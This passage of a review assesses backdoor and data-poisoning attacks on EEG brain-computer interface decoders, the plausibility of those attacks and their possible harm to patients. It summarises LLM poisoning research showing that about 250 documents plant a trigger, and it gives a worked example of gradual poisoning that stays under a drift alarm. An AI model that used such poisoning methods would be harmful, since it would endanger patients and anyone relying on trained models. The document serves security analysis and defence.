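The design probably matters more. ShallowCNN, like common spatial patterns, in effect measures power, and a narrow pulse adds little of it. A further test by Jiang and colleagues supports this explanation. They paired common spatial patterns with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap. Trained on clean data, this decoder reached 72% and 80% on the two motor-imagery sets, so it had clearly learned its task, unlike the near-chance decoder in the preprint by Meng and colleagues. After poisoning, the pulse almost never fooled it.

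ShallowCNN is much less resistant to other triggers. Jiang and colleagues also tried a pattern that jumps at random between zero and full height. With random selection, it succeeded against ShallowCNN 84% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the narrow pulse. Both triggers have the same peak height, but the random pattern changes the signal much more because it is at its peak about four-fifths of the time, compared with one-fifth for the narrow pulse. A manufacturer that chose ShallowCNN for safety might therefore only force an attacker to use a stronger trigger.

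### Pretrained models and foundation models

The fine-tuning experiment also approximates, on a small scale, what happens when a developer downloads a poisoned pretrained network instead of the recordings and retrains it on a patient's clean trials. A malicious supplier wouldn't have to poison the data, because anyone who controls the model file can alter the parameters directly. Bagley and colleagues note that this kind of attack is well established outside EEG.

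EEG foundation models may lead more developers to depend on downloaded models. These large networks learn general features from pooled recordings, and developers then adapt them to a task. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines three that anyone can download. LaBraM learned from about 2,500 hours of EEG, CBraMod used about 9,000 hours from a single hospital archive, and the third used about 60,000 hours from 92 datasets. Few developers could check that much data themselves, and someone who tampered with any of the 92 datasets could get poisoned data into the third model's training.

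How the developer adapts the model affects whether a backdoor survives. The developer can freeze the pretrained part and train only a small classifier on top of it, or retrain the whole network. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which backdoors survived when developers retrained only the last layer, and image studies in which retraining the whole network on clean data almost eliminated them. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), the better-performing method depended on the model. On a four-class motor-imagery dataset, CBraMod scored 40% when frozen and 30% when fully retrained (chance is 25%), but three other models did better with full retraining.

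### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Evidence from large language models suggests that the share of poisoned data does not determine whether an attack succeeds. A very large training set may therefore offer little protection, because an attacker may not have to alter a great many recordings.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20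 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

As with the EEG decoders, clean examples lack the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor, however many there are. But when Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. They also found that when they fine-tuned an existing model, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

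Bagley and colleagues advise developers to assume that the result carries over to transformer-based foundation models for brain data unless someone shows otherwise, though they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this assumption, or any poisoning experiment on an EEG foundation model. The closest research concerns other threats. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) uses public EEG foundation models to design evasion attacks that also work on private decoders built from those models, without querying the decoders. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) examines what such models reveal about the people recorded.

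The advice is a sensible precaution, but its prediction may not hold for EEG models. During pretraining, a language model learns to produce text, which is the behaviour the poisoned documents corrupt. The three EEG models instead learn to fill in hidden stretches of signal, without labels. An attacker who poisoned only the pretraining recordings would have no "right hand" label to attach to the trigger, because the developer adds the classes later. The attack on pooled trials described above therefore wouldn't work there without changes. The fine-tuning result is a closer match, because fine-tuning an EEG decoder does use labels.

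The existing EEG experiments can't show whether attack success depends on the number of poisoned trials or their share of the dataset. Jiang and colleagues found that attack success rose as they raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%, but each dataset stayed the same size, so the number and share rose together. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the number of poisoned trials fixed at, say, 60 while adding clean recordings. If attack success held steady, a few minutes of poisoned EEG could be enough for an attack even in a very large collection. If it fell, large collections would be safer than the language-model result suggests.

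### Federated training

In federated training, several sites build a shared decoder without handing over their recordings. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a central server. The server averages them,

θ = Σₖ (sₖ/S) θₖ,

where θₖ are the parameters from site k, sₖ is its number of trials and S is the total. It then sends the average back for another round. In *SAFE* (2026), a design for EEG interfaces, each person whose recordings train the decoder acts as a site, and a trusted institution such as a hospital runs the server.

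In federated learning, an attacker needs to control the recordings or the training software at one site. The server never receives the EEG, so it can't search for a repeating pulse or compare one contributor's labels with another's. Bagley and colleagues add that honest sites also send quite different updates because their data differ, so a malicious update can look like an honest one. A dishonest server could also poison the model for everyone.

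The EEG evidence is limited. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation-Based Federated Learning Defense to Mitigate Threats in EEG Signal Classification*, used five sets of emotion recordings and poisoned 20% of the training data by moving labels up one category and swapping the values of the most and least important features. They report that this could harm ordinary federated training, but show the results only as curves. Their classifiers were ensembles of decision trees, which have no parameters that a server could average in the way the paper describes, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined them. A related study, *Investigating How Data Poising Attacks Can Impact An EEG-Based Federated Learning Model*, concerns systems meant to detect insider threats.

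No published experiment seems to have planted a triggered backdoor through federated EEG training, but the attack has worked in medical imaging. In *Secure yet fragile*, backdoors planted by compromised sites succeeded up to 100% of the time when the server simply averaged the sites' updates. Some other ways of combining the updates resisted the backdoors on some datasets but failed on others. There is no obvious reason why EEG would be immune, but its noise and the differences between people could raise or lower the success rate.

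### Recalibration and gradual poisoning

A decoder may keep changing after the device reaches a patient. The software can refit it to the patient's latest sessions, or the manufacturer can pool sessions from many patients and train a new version. An attacker who altered one patient's sessions would mainly affect that patient through refitting, but could affect every user through pooled training. In the United States, the regulator can authorise some of these updates in advance.

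The attacker would need access to the stored sessions, their labels, or the software that retrains and distributes the model. Bagley and colleagues warn that altered records in cloud storage look as legitimate as the records around them and may feed into later training for months or years before anyone notices.

Language-model research gives some reason to think a backdoor could be harder to plant in a single patient's calibration data. If the patient supplies 144 trials, poisoning 5% of them, the same share as in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, means altering only seven. That may be too few if the attack requires a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share.

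An attacker can poison data without a trigger by changing it gradually, so that each update looks like ordinary adaptation. Suppose a decoder scores each trial. Left-hand trials centre on −1 and right-hand trials on +1, and the decoder chooses "right" for any score above a threshold of 0. After each session, the software resets the threshold to the midpoint between the two classes in the stored recordings and raises an alarm if the threshold moves by more than 0.2.

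Suppose an attacker can edit the stored recordings but not the live signal. The attacker raises the stored scores by 0.1 after the first session, by 0.2 after the second, and so on. The threshold moves by only 0.1 each time, so the alarm never sounds. After ten sessions, the threshold is 1.0, in the middle of the genuine right-hand scores, and the decoder misses about half of the patient's attempts to use the right hand.

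Bagley and colleagues consider EEG interfaces exceptionally vulnerable to this because the signal already drifts with the time of day, medication, the course of a disease, the contact between electrode and skin, and the brain's own adaptation. A clinician who sees performance decline could reasonably blame one of these and recalibrate, which could give the attacker another batch of data to alter. Bagley and colleagues also say that existing drift detectors can't distinguish an attack from natural change, but they offer no experiment of their own to support this. In the example above, comparing the threshold with its original value instead of the previous one would reveal the accumulated shift, but not whether an attacker or ten weeks of changing medication caused it.

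## How plausible is such an attack outside the laboratory?

Each part of a backdoor attack on a patient's device looks possible, but nobody appears to have carried out a complete attack on a device in use. An attacker would have to get poisoned trials into a real product's training data, and the backdoor would have to survive the rest of development. The trigger would then have to enter a live signal at a useful moment. The attacker would also need a reason to choose this method over easier ones.

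### What the attacker needs

Access to training data is probably the easiest part of an attack. An attacker can get in through public datasets and downloaded models, and perhaps through customers' own recordings. Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* reports that Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, confirmed to the journal *Science* that it had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of its users' brain recordings. Emotiv, an American competitor, acknowledged that it also uses some customers' data to develop a model.

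Someone may therefore be able to contribute to a training set just by buying a headset and wearing it. A person who wore it for eight hours of sleep a night would record 500 hours, or one percent of a 50,000-hour training set, in about nine weeks. But the company may assign the labels itself, and it can limit how much each user contributes or drop recordings that look odd. Muse is also a wellness product with only a few sensors. Some medical developers, however, train on large collections. *Данные мозга пользователей тайно передают нейросетям* (2026) describes a start-up, Piramidal, whose model learned from thousands of hours of recordings and identified nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study.

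The backdoor then has to survive development. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on a new user's clean trials weakened backdoors without reliably removing them, and attacks worked poorly when the new user's task differed. A real product adds obstacles because the developer may use different electrodes, relabel the recordings, discard sessions with a poor signal or replace the dataset before release. Medical devices often take years to develop, so someone who poisons a public dataset today can't know which product will use it, or for which commands.

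That delay also limits the possible motives. Poisoning a public dataset is a poor way to harm a particular patient, because that patient may never use a decoder trained on it. It suits an attacker who wants to affect many people and is willing to wait, or an insider who already knows which data a product will use. Criminals who want money can instead use ransomware, a proven method that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks across all industries between January and September 2025. An extortionist could also threaten to reveal a trigger, or falsely claim to have planted one, and a manufacturer might struggle to disprove the claim.

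Poisoning that only degrades a decoder is more plausible in the field than a backdoor. It requires no live trigger, so the attacker never has to go near the patient or the device. A competitor or a vandal might have reason enough to do it, and careless labelling could produce the same fault without an attacker. However, a developer is more likely to notice it than a backdoor during ordinary testing.

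### Sending a signal into the headset

A backdoor attacker can deliver the trigger through software or through the air. Two groups have shown that radio waves can add a false signal to an EEG recording. Neither group poisoned a decoder, but their work is relevant to whether a trigger could reach one.

Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, placed an electrode cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp. They transmitted a radio signal from 1.04 metres away, with its strength rising and falling in the pattern of a slow wave. The cap was connected to an OpenBCI Cyton board, which amplifies and digitises EEG. Such circuits aren't perfectly linear, so they partly recover the slow wave from the radio signal, and it appears in the recording as if it came from the electrodes.

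Hossen and colleagues then tested the effect on seizure detection with a public dataset from the University of Bonn. It contains 500 EEG segments of 23.6 seconds each, of which 100 show seizures. They trained six classifiers on three quarters of the segments. They scaled the signals recorded from the watermelon to the size of the Bonn EEG, used a computer to add them to the remaining 125 segments, and filtered the result to 0.53–40 hertz. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

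| | No injection | 10 Hz sine wave | Noise at 4–7 Hz (theta band) | Noise in the alpha band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.2 | 47.2 | 67.2 | 94.4 |
| Support vector machine | 99.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 97.6 |
| Decision tree | 97.6 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 84.8 |
| Random forest | 99.2 | 83.2 | 20.0 | 77.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.8 | 79.2 | 27.2 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional network | 99.2 | 36.8 | 20.0 | 21.6 |

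Only 25 of the 125 test segments contain seizures, so a classifier that labelled every segment normal would score 80%. A score of 20% means that the classifier labelled every segment a seizure. Most errors were normal segments labelled as seizures, probably because seizures produce large signals, so almost any extra activity makes a normal segment look more like a seizure. Hossen and colleagues left open whether an attacker could design a wave that hides a real seizure, which would be the more dangerous error.

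The results also depend heavily on the injected signal. Noise in the alpha band hardly affected the support vector machine, while noise in the slower theta band made it almost useless. An attacker who knew nothing about the classifier might therefore have to try several signals.

The watermelon test shows that a false signal can enter the hardware, but it is weaker evidence that the same would happen with a patient wearing the cap. A watermelon has no brain activity, and the researchers chose the size of the injected signal relative to the EEG instead of measuring it on a person. They expect suitable equipment could fit in a backpack and work through a wall or a table, but the accuracy figures come from signals injected at a single distance.

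In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) took over working interfaces by using radio to inject false brain waves into three kinds of equipment: a research device from Neuroelectrics, the open-source OpenBCI, and a consumer Muse headband. They made a virtual keyboard type any character they wanted, crashed a drone, and caused a meditation program to report a state the user wasn't in.

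The vulnerability database Vulners lists this attack for the Muse 2, with a severity of 6.5 out of 10. According to the entry, the attack is low in complexity and requires no account on the device or action by the user, but the attacker has to be nearby. The entry also gives a chance of about 0.1% that anyone will exploit the weakness in the near future. Such estimates rely mostly on attacks that leave traces on computer networks, so they might miss radio attacks made from close by.

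Both experiments make a radio trigger more plausible. Meng and colleagues proposed that an attacker could add their pulse while the device records, but in their tests they added it to stored data. A transmitted pulse would probably arrive distorted, since Hossen and colleagues found extra frequencies in their injected sine waves. The distortion might not matter much, because Meng and colleagues' backdoors tolerated moderate changes to the pulse. Still, no published test seems to have shown a radio signal triggering a backdoored decoder while a person wore the headset.

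### Weakly protected headsets and the NERVE attacks

An attacker could also target the software that handles EEG. The security company IOActive (2016) remotely crashed several programs that receive and distribute EEG, in one case with a malformed file header. Crashing a program doesn't insert a trigger, but an attacker who controlled one could change what the decoder receives, because these programs handle the signal between the headset and the decoder.

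Later surveys found much more. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces*, recalls that he, Zahra Tarkhani and colleagues had found over 300 vulnerabilities in the software of commodity headsets by 2022. In September 2026 the group released a preprint, *NERVE Attacks*, which sorts attacks on EEG interfaces into five types. Madhavapeddy, one of its co-authors, describes them as follows:

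- Neuro-mimetic forgery creates a plausible brain signal that the decoder accepts, without using any data from the user.
- Evasion via desynchronisation shifts the signal by a fraction of a second, so that the features the decoder needs fall outside the stretch it examines.
- Replay-based hijacking records a real segment of the user's EEG and sends it again over the wireless link, which repeats the command.
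- Vein tapping exploits unencrypted radio links, missing authentication, model files that anyone can read, and errors in the manufacturers' software libraries.
- Embedded backdoors are tampered models that behave normally until they receive a trigger disguised as an eye blink, a muscle twitch or mains interference.

Only the last type requires a tampered decoder. The others work against a decoder that its developer trained honestly.

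Triggers disguised as blinks or twitches could remove one of the attacker's main difficulties, because the patient's own blink could set off the backdoor without anyone transmitting a signal. Few people would find such a trigger suspicious, since EEG recordings are full of blinks and twitches. But the attacker would lose control over when the fault occurs, and the backdoor would be harder to hide because people also blink often in the recordings that developers use for testing. A decoder that output "right hand" for every blink would do badly in those tests unless the developer had removed the blinks first, which might also remove the trigger. An attacker would need something rarer, such as an unusual pattern of blinks.

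Mains interference would work best as a trigger against decoders that receive unfiltered or lightly filtered signals, because the usual filtering removes most of it. Poor wiring in any room could also activate the trigger, which would put patients at risk without any further action by the attacker.

The group built a framework called EEGle to search for these weaknesses, and Madhavapeddy reports that it exposed 17 new attacks specific to brain interfaces. He also says that large language models can now supply the physiological values needed to forge a motor-imagery signal, so the attacker needs no expertise in neuroscience. If so, a lack of skill will stop fewer attackers, though this applies to forgery at least as much as to poisoning.

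The group's main demonstration used the BCI game from CYBATHLON 2024, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. The player moves a cursor, steers a wheelchair, and operates an ice machine with a robotic arm. The researchers hijacked all three tasks in about eight seconds, using replayed EEG, altered replays and synthetic signals. A wrong classification in the ice-machine task could tip the robotic arm over.

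This convincingly demonstrates that someone who gains access to the signal can control the game. It is much weaker evidence for backdoors, because the takeover Madhavapeddy describes didn't depend on one. The work is a preprint, and for now the main public account comes from one of its co-authors. A game also lacks the emergency stops and other safeguards that a real wheelchair might have.

### Why would anyone choose poisoning?

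An attacker who can insert a trigger into the live signal may also be able to insert a false command, which would make poisoning unnecessary. People with access to the hardware often have no need for poisoning either. Bagley and colleagues warn that someone in the supply chain could replace a device's firmware, the low-level software built into it, and leave a hidden way in that survives a factory reset. Someone who controls the firmware could alter the decoder's output directly.

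Poisoning looked more attractive before the radio attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) called the pulse backdoor the most practical attack on EEG interfaces to date because it overcame the obstacles to evasion attacks, including the need to know when a trial starts. The radio attacks came two years later and worked on real equipment without access to the training data.

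An attacker without precise timing could probably stop someone from typing with a P300 speller but not choose what it types. If the trigger runs continuously, the poisoned decoder classifies every flash as a target, and no letter stands out. To select a letter, the attacker would have to switch the trigger on only for the flashes that include it. Flashes often follow each other within a second, so a trigger meant for one could also affect the next. Motor imagery decoders are more vulnerable because a continuous trigger can make them output "right hand" repeatedly.

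The published poisoning experiments on EEG decoders took place offline, mostly with public recordings, so they don't test what happens when someone is using a device. The decoder classified stored trials one at a time. A real user would notice unexpected movements and might stop, try again or take off the headset. Many devices also combine several decisions before they act, which can weaken an attack that succeeds only occasionally but hardly affects one that succeeds on nearly every trial.

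Some manufacturers avoid outside data by recording all their training data under their own supervision, or by training each decoder only on data from the person who will use it. An outsider would then have to gain access to the manufacturer's files or the patient's stored sessions. The experiments used small public datasets, so they show what is possible when developers rely on such data, but not how many medical products are built that way.

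Calibration is a less certain protection. INSIDE Institute for NeuroAI's *Brain Signal-Based Control Moves Beyond the Lab* (2026), a press release with no detailed data, claims that two people with movement disorders controlled an action game after about five minutes of calibration. If each labelled trial took eight seconds, five minutes would yield fewer than 40 trials. One of Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments used only slightly less clean data, and the backdoor in EEGNet mostly survived. A decoder trained only on the user's own calibration trials would avoid any poison in other people's recordings, but it would also lose the benefit of that data.

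A backdoor still has some advantages. The trigger can be much simpler than a convincing imitation of brain activity, and in some experiments it was very small compared with the raw EEG. One poisoned decoder can also affect every user of a product, whereas a replay attack needs a recording from each victim. After an incident, an investigator might find no sign of intrusion in the device's logs and see only a decoding error. These advantages matter most to a well-resourced attacker who values secrecy and least to someone who wants quick disruption.

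### How security researchers rate the threat

In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to rank attacks by plausibility, but they analyse implants. They consider an average patient with a wireless implant and group attacks by the access required: physical contact, a direct connection such as a paired phone, the same local network, or a network anywhere in the world. They judge physical compromise less likely than remote attack, partly because an implant is hard to reach. That reason doesn't apply to an EEG headset, which someone can pick up from a table.

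Their model contains seven risks:

- improper access to unencrypted stored data
- an invalid software update that disables the device
- a malicious software update that takes it over
- interception of data in transmission
- unauthorised changes to settings
- unauthorised access to data or settings
- needless exposure to wireless attacks

The abstract promises a prediction of how likely each category is, but the table gives no likelihoods. Data poisoning has no entry.

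The malicious update comes closest to data poisoning. Schroder and colleagues recommend that devices check whether anyone has altered an update on its way to the patient, but a decoder poisoned through its training data would pass that check because the manufacturer itself built and released it.

Schroder and colleagues later call adversarial machine learning the "primary risk" to these devices, at least until the devices can run more AI models themselves. Their example is an evasion attack that changes what the patient sees or hears to disturb the decoder's input, so it does not directly support taking poisoning seriously. They don't explain why this risk ranks above the seven in their table, so the statement is best read as a judgement rather than a result of their threat model.

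Schroder and colleagues expect average patients to face opportunistic attackers with little skill, and prominent people to face more targeted attacks. An unskilled opportunist is unlikely to poison a shared dataset, wait for a manufacturer to use it and later deliver a trigger. A well-funded group willing to wait is a more likely attacker, and Schroder and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed attackers may develop threats outside their model. Easier tools may change part of this assessment, but an attacker couldn't use them to find out which dataset a future product will use.

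### Has it happened?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of data poisoning against an EEG device in use. The known attacks on EEG equipment are demonstrations by researchers, including the radio injections, the NERVE takeover and IOActive's crashes. Schroder and colleagues point to ransomware attacks on hospitals and a 2011 demonstration in which researchers hijacked an insulin pump, but neither involved poisoned training data.

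This record is only mildly reassuring. EEG-controlled devices have few users so far, which gives attackers few targets and investigators few chances to find an attack. The effects of a successful backdoor would also be easy to mistake for ordinary decoder errors. A patient who makes 400 attempts a day with a decoder that is right 75% of the time would expect about 100 errors, and chance alone would often move the daily total by eight or nine. A trigger that spoiled five attempts would add about four errors, too few for the patient or a clinician to notice in the total.

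A poisoned decoder that failed more often might prompt a complaint, but the clinic would probably blame the signal's natural drift. To confirm an attack, someone would have to keep the raw EEG from the moment of failure, obtain the exact version of the decoder in use and trace its training data. Without all three steps, a poisoning incident could be recorded as a device malfunction or never reported.

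## What could a poisoned decoder do to a patient?

A wrong output from a decoder injures someone only if the device acts on it and nothing stops it in time, so the same backdoor could be a nuisance in one product and life-threatening in another.

Nobody is known to have used a poisoned decoder against a patient, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of attack. In the table, "demonstrated" means researchers forced a wrong output on working equipment, "simulated" means they used stored recordings or a game, and "argued" means nobody has tested the harm.

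| Device | Possible harm | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speller | False messages, or loss of communication | Demonstrated by radio injection (Armengol-Urpi and colleagues); simulated on stored EEG (*Tiny noise, big mistakes*) |
| Wheelchair or exoskeleton | Collision or fall | Simulated in the NERVE game; demonstrated only on a drone (Armengol-Urpi and colleagues) |
| Seizure detector | Late or missing treatment | Argued; injected signals mostly caused false alarms (Hossen and colleagues) |
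| Test of awareness | An aware patient judged unaware | Argued |
| Stroke rehabilitation | Lost recovery | Argued |

### Spellers

*Tiny noise, big mistakes* gives the most detailed evidence of what someone could do with control over a speller's output. It describes an evasion attack, so it isn't evidence of how easily an attacker could poison a speller. The researchers computed a small disturbance in advance from a person's earlier EEG, then added it to that person's later recordings when the row and column of the attacker's chosen character flashed.

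When each row and column flashed 15 times, the P300 speller typed the attacker's character 95% of the time for one person and 91% for the other. It typed the character the user wanted 4% to 5% of the time, slightly above the 2.8% expected from guessing among 36 characters. Random noise of the same strength hardly affected the speller. The researchers report that the attack also worked on recordings from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

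Another attack targeted a speller in which 40 characters flicker at slightly different rates and the decoder looks for the matching rhythm in the EEG. The test used the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller normally worked best. The attack succeeded at least 75% of the time for six of them but only 17% for one, so even a tailored attack doesn't work on everyone.

A wrong letter becomes dangerous when the message is about pain, medication, consent to treatment or a call for help. The user can usually see the wrong letter on the screen, but the delete key is often in the same grid and has to be selected through the same poisoned decoder. Automatic correction could fail too, because a speller would keep the wrong letters if its error detector carried the "good feedback" backdoor that Meng and colleagues planted.

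Still, an attacker without precise timing can disrupt a P300 speller more easily than control what it spells, so the more likely harm from a backdoor is that the user can no longer communicate.

### Users who cannot report a fault

A person with advanced ALS may have no way to report a faulty speller except through the speller itself. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* describes two possible harms: an attacker could change the meaning of the patient's sentences without the patient being able to do anything about it, or the patient could give up and doctors could conclude that the patient can't communicate at all.

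The second mistake would be easy to make, because the disease itself can take away a patient's ability to use a speller.

A second channel of communication helps, even a crude one. If the patient still has some eye movement, they and their carers can agree on a signal, such as looking up for "yes". If not, a carer can ask a question and then its opposite. If a trigger forces the answer "yes", the patient will seem to agree to both. Asking the patient to spell a known word every morning would catch a decoder that has become less accurate overall, but it would miss a backdoor unless the trigger was present during the test.

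### Wheelchairs and exoskeletons

If a decoder outputs "left" when the user wants to go straight on, the wheelchair may hit something or drop off a kerb. The user notices at once but may be unable to stop the chair. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* warns that feedback could come too late in such devices, and that an attacker could wait for a critical moment.

The severity of the harm depends on how much the decoder controls. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* describes a wheelchair that turns left when the user imagines moving the left hand, turns right when the user thinks of associated words, and goes forward when the user rests. A wrong output changes the chair's course immediately, and because resting means forward, a user who gives up trying to steer may keep moving. In another design, the user picks a location and the chair drives there, avoiding obstacles with a laser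 scanner. A wrong output in this design would more likely take the user safely to the wrong place.

The laser scanner is a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on the EEG. In *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, 18 of the reviewed papers (27%) explicitly discussed combining decoder output with sensor data, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. Other systems may use sensors that their papers don't discuss. But a sensor that detects walls may miss a downward step, and it would detect no obstacle on a clear path into a road.

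Some safeguards themselves depend on a decoder. One wheelchair uses the P300 to choose a destination and a faster motor-imagery decoder to stop. *EEG-Based BCI Control Schemes for Lower-Limb Assistive-Robots* calls this combination safe enough for real driving. That may be true of ordinary errors, but a backdoor in the motor-imagery decoder could disable the stop command. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a robot whose user can veto a movement through the error-related response. The decoder detected that response with about 70% accuracy, so the veto was unreliable even without an attack, and the "good feedback" backdoor would suppress it.

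A physical stop switch bypasses the decoder, but many people who need an EEG wheelchair can't press one. The switch protects them only if a helper is within reach or they can operate it with whatever movement they have left.

Obstacle sensing protects exoskeleton wearers less, because their main danger is losing balance. The decoder often gives only a general command, such as "step", and the exoskeleton uses its own sensors to carry it out. This local control can keep a joint within its safe range, but a correctly executed step can still cause a fall if the wearer isn't ready for it.

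### Why voting can make a backdoor stronger

Suppose that, to reduce errors, a device chooses between left and right by taking the majority of five decisions, and each decision is wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong action is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five wrong decisions. With ordinary errors at 35%, the terms are 0.181, 0.049 and 0.005, which add up to about 24%, so voting removes about a third of the errors. With a trigger that succeeds 90% of the time, they are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, which add up to about 99%. The 35% and 90% rates are close to those of EEGNet on the error-response data in the preprint by Meng and colleagues, with the strongest pulse.

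Majority voting weakens a trigger that works less than half the time, because it makes the more common outcome even more common. The weakest pulse in the same experiment succeeded 17% of the time, and a majority vote of five would reduce that to about 4%.

Independence is a strong assumption. A loose electrode or a tired user can spoil several decisions in a row, and if all five were always right or wrong together, voting would leave the error rate at 35%. Similarly, a 90% success rate could mean that the trigger always works on nine users out of ten and never on the tenth, in which case voting would not change it. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones calculated assuming independence.

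The speller attack followed the same pattern. When the number of flashes per row and column rose from 5 to 15, ordinary accuracy rose from 64% to 91% for one person and from 79% to 93% for the other. The attacker's success rate also rose, from 83% to 95% for the first person and from 71% to 91% for the second. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* attributes the attacker's improvement to the extra opportunities to add the disturbance.

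If a stricter rule required all five decisions to agree, the trigger would succeed 59% of the time, but the device would carry out only 12% of the user's genuine commands.

### Seizure detectors

When a detector misses a seizure, treatment may start late, and a prolonged seizure can damage the brain. Someone at the bedside will usually notice convulsions, but some seizures, especially in critically ill patients, cause few visible signs, and staff may depend on the EEG to find them. If the record shows fewer seizures than the patient had, a doctor could also conclude that a drug is working, or that the patient needs less of it.

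If a poisoned detector misses a seizure, a clinician can still find it by reading the whole recording, but not by reviewing only the segments the software flagged. The attacker wouldn't need precise timing, because a trigger that ran continuously could stop the detector from flagging seizures for hours.

Nobody seems to have shown this with a poisoned detector. The radio signals that Hossen and colleagues tested mostly caused false alarms instead. False alarms can also do harm, because patients may get drugs they don't need and staff may start to ignore the alarm.

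Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either danger when most segments are normal. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* argues that medical classifiers should be assessed by the types of error they make and the impact of those errors.

### Tests of awareness

Some patients who seem unresponsive can still follow instructions in their minds. In one kind of test, a clinician repeatedly asks the patient to imagine moving a hand or to rest, and a decoder uses the patient's EEG to tell the two apart. If the decoder's accuracy is clearly better than chance, the patient is probably aware.

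A faulty decoder is especially dangerous here because its failure looks like a medical finding. Suppose a trigger makes it output "rest" on every trial. If half the instructions were to rest, it scores 50%, which is what the clinician would expect from an unaware patient. Crude poisoning that ruined the decoder would have the same effect without a trigger. Making an unaware patient seem aware would be harder, since the attacker would have to match the trigger to the instructions.

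An aware patient who fails the test may receive less pain relief or rehabilitation, and the result could influence a decision to withdraw life support. The patient can't object, so protection has to come from repeated bedside examinations, brain imaging or a second EEG test with a different decoder. Testing a healthy volunteer first would expose a ruined decoder, but probably not a backdoor. Meng et al. and Armengol-Urpi et al. both warn of misdiagnosis, though neither group tested an attack on an awareness assessment.

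### Rehabilitation

Stroke rehabilitation with a BCI relies on neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change in response to experience. If a poisoned decoder moves the patient's hand while they rest, or ignores their attempts to move it, the patient gets the wrong feedback. The most likely harm is wasted therapy during a period when recovery is possible. The patient might also learn a harmful pattern of brain activity, but this is more speculative.

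The patient may feel that the brace's movements don't match their attempts and say so, unless the stroke has affected their speech or sensation. A therapist can't see an attempt that produces no movement, and slow progress after a stroke has many other explanations. Regular tests of the hand without the device would show that therapy isn't working, but not why. Limits on the brace's force and range protect against more direct injuries, such as a sudden pull on a stiff hand, whatever the decoder does.

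### Estimating the risk

Manufacturers generally assess such harms under ISO 14971, which *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* describes as the main risk-management document for British and US regulators. The standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

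*A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* (Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of harm into P1, the chance that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the chance that it then leads to harm. For a wheelchair, the hazard might be the moving chair, the hazardous situation a wrong turn towards a staircase, and the harm a broken hip. If ordinary errors caused such a turn once in 1,000 trips, and one of these turns in 20 ended in a fall that broke a hip, the probability of harm would be 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000 trips. The manufacturer would weigh that figure against the severity of the injury.

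This calculation works for random errors, which occur regardless of where the chair is. An attacker can wait until the chair is beside the stairs and the helper has left, which raises both P1 and P2. The manufacturer would also need to estimate how often attacks will happen, and there are no past cases to base this on. Even past cases would be a limited guide, because attackers change their methods when defences improve. A backdoor could also affect every chair with the same decoder at once, whereas random errors would usually spread accidents out over time.

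Pohjosaho and colleagues say that the standard implicitly assumes that causes are not malicious and that probabilities can be estimated. This criticism fits the standard's method better than its scope, since the 2019 edition explicitly includes data and systems security. The accompanying guidance from ISO (2020) also has sections on security vulnerabilities and on risks whose probability cannot be estimated. In practice, a manufacturer may still overlook a threat to its data. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* points out that such threats may not count as device hazards until a clear causal link to clinical harm is established.

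The US FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) states that historical data and modelling can't give the likelihood of a security incident. It recommends a separate security assessment based on exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. Pohjosaho and colleagues connect this to the safety assessment by replacing P1 with exploitability and P2 with the chance of detecting an attack in time to respond. P2 then reflects how much harder an attack on a speller is to detect when its user can't report a fault. But the scores are still judgements, and each product has its own scales, so two manufacturers could rate the same backdoor very differently.

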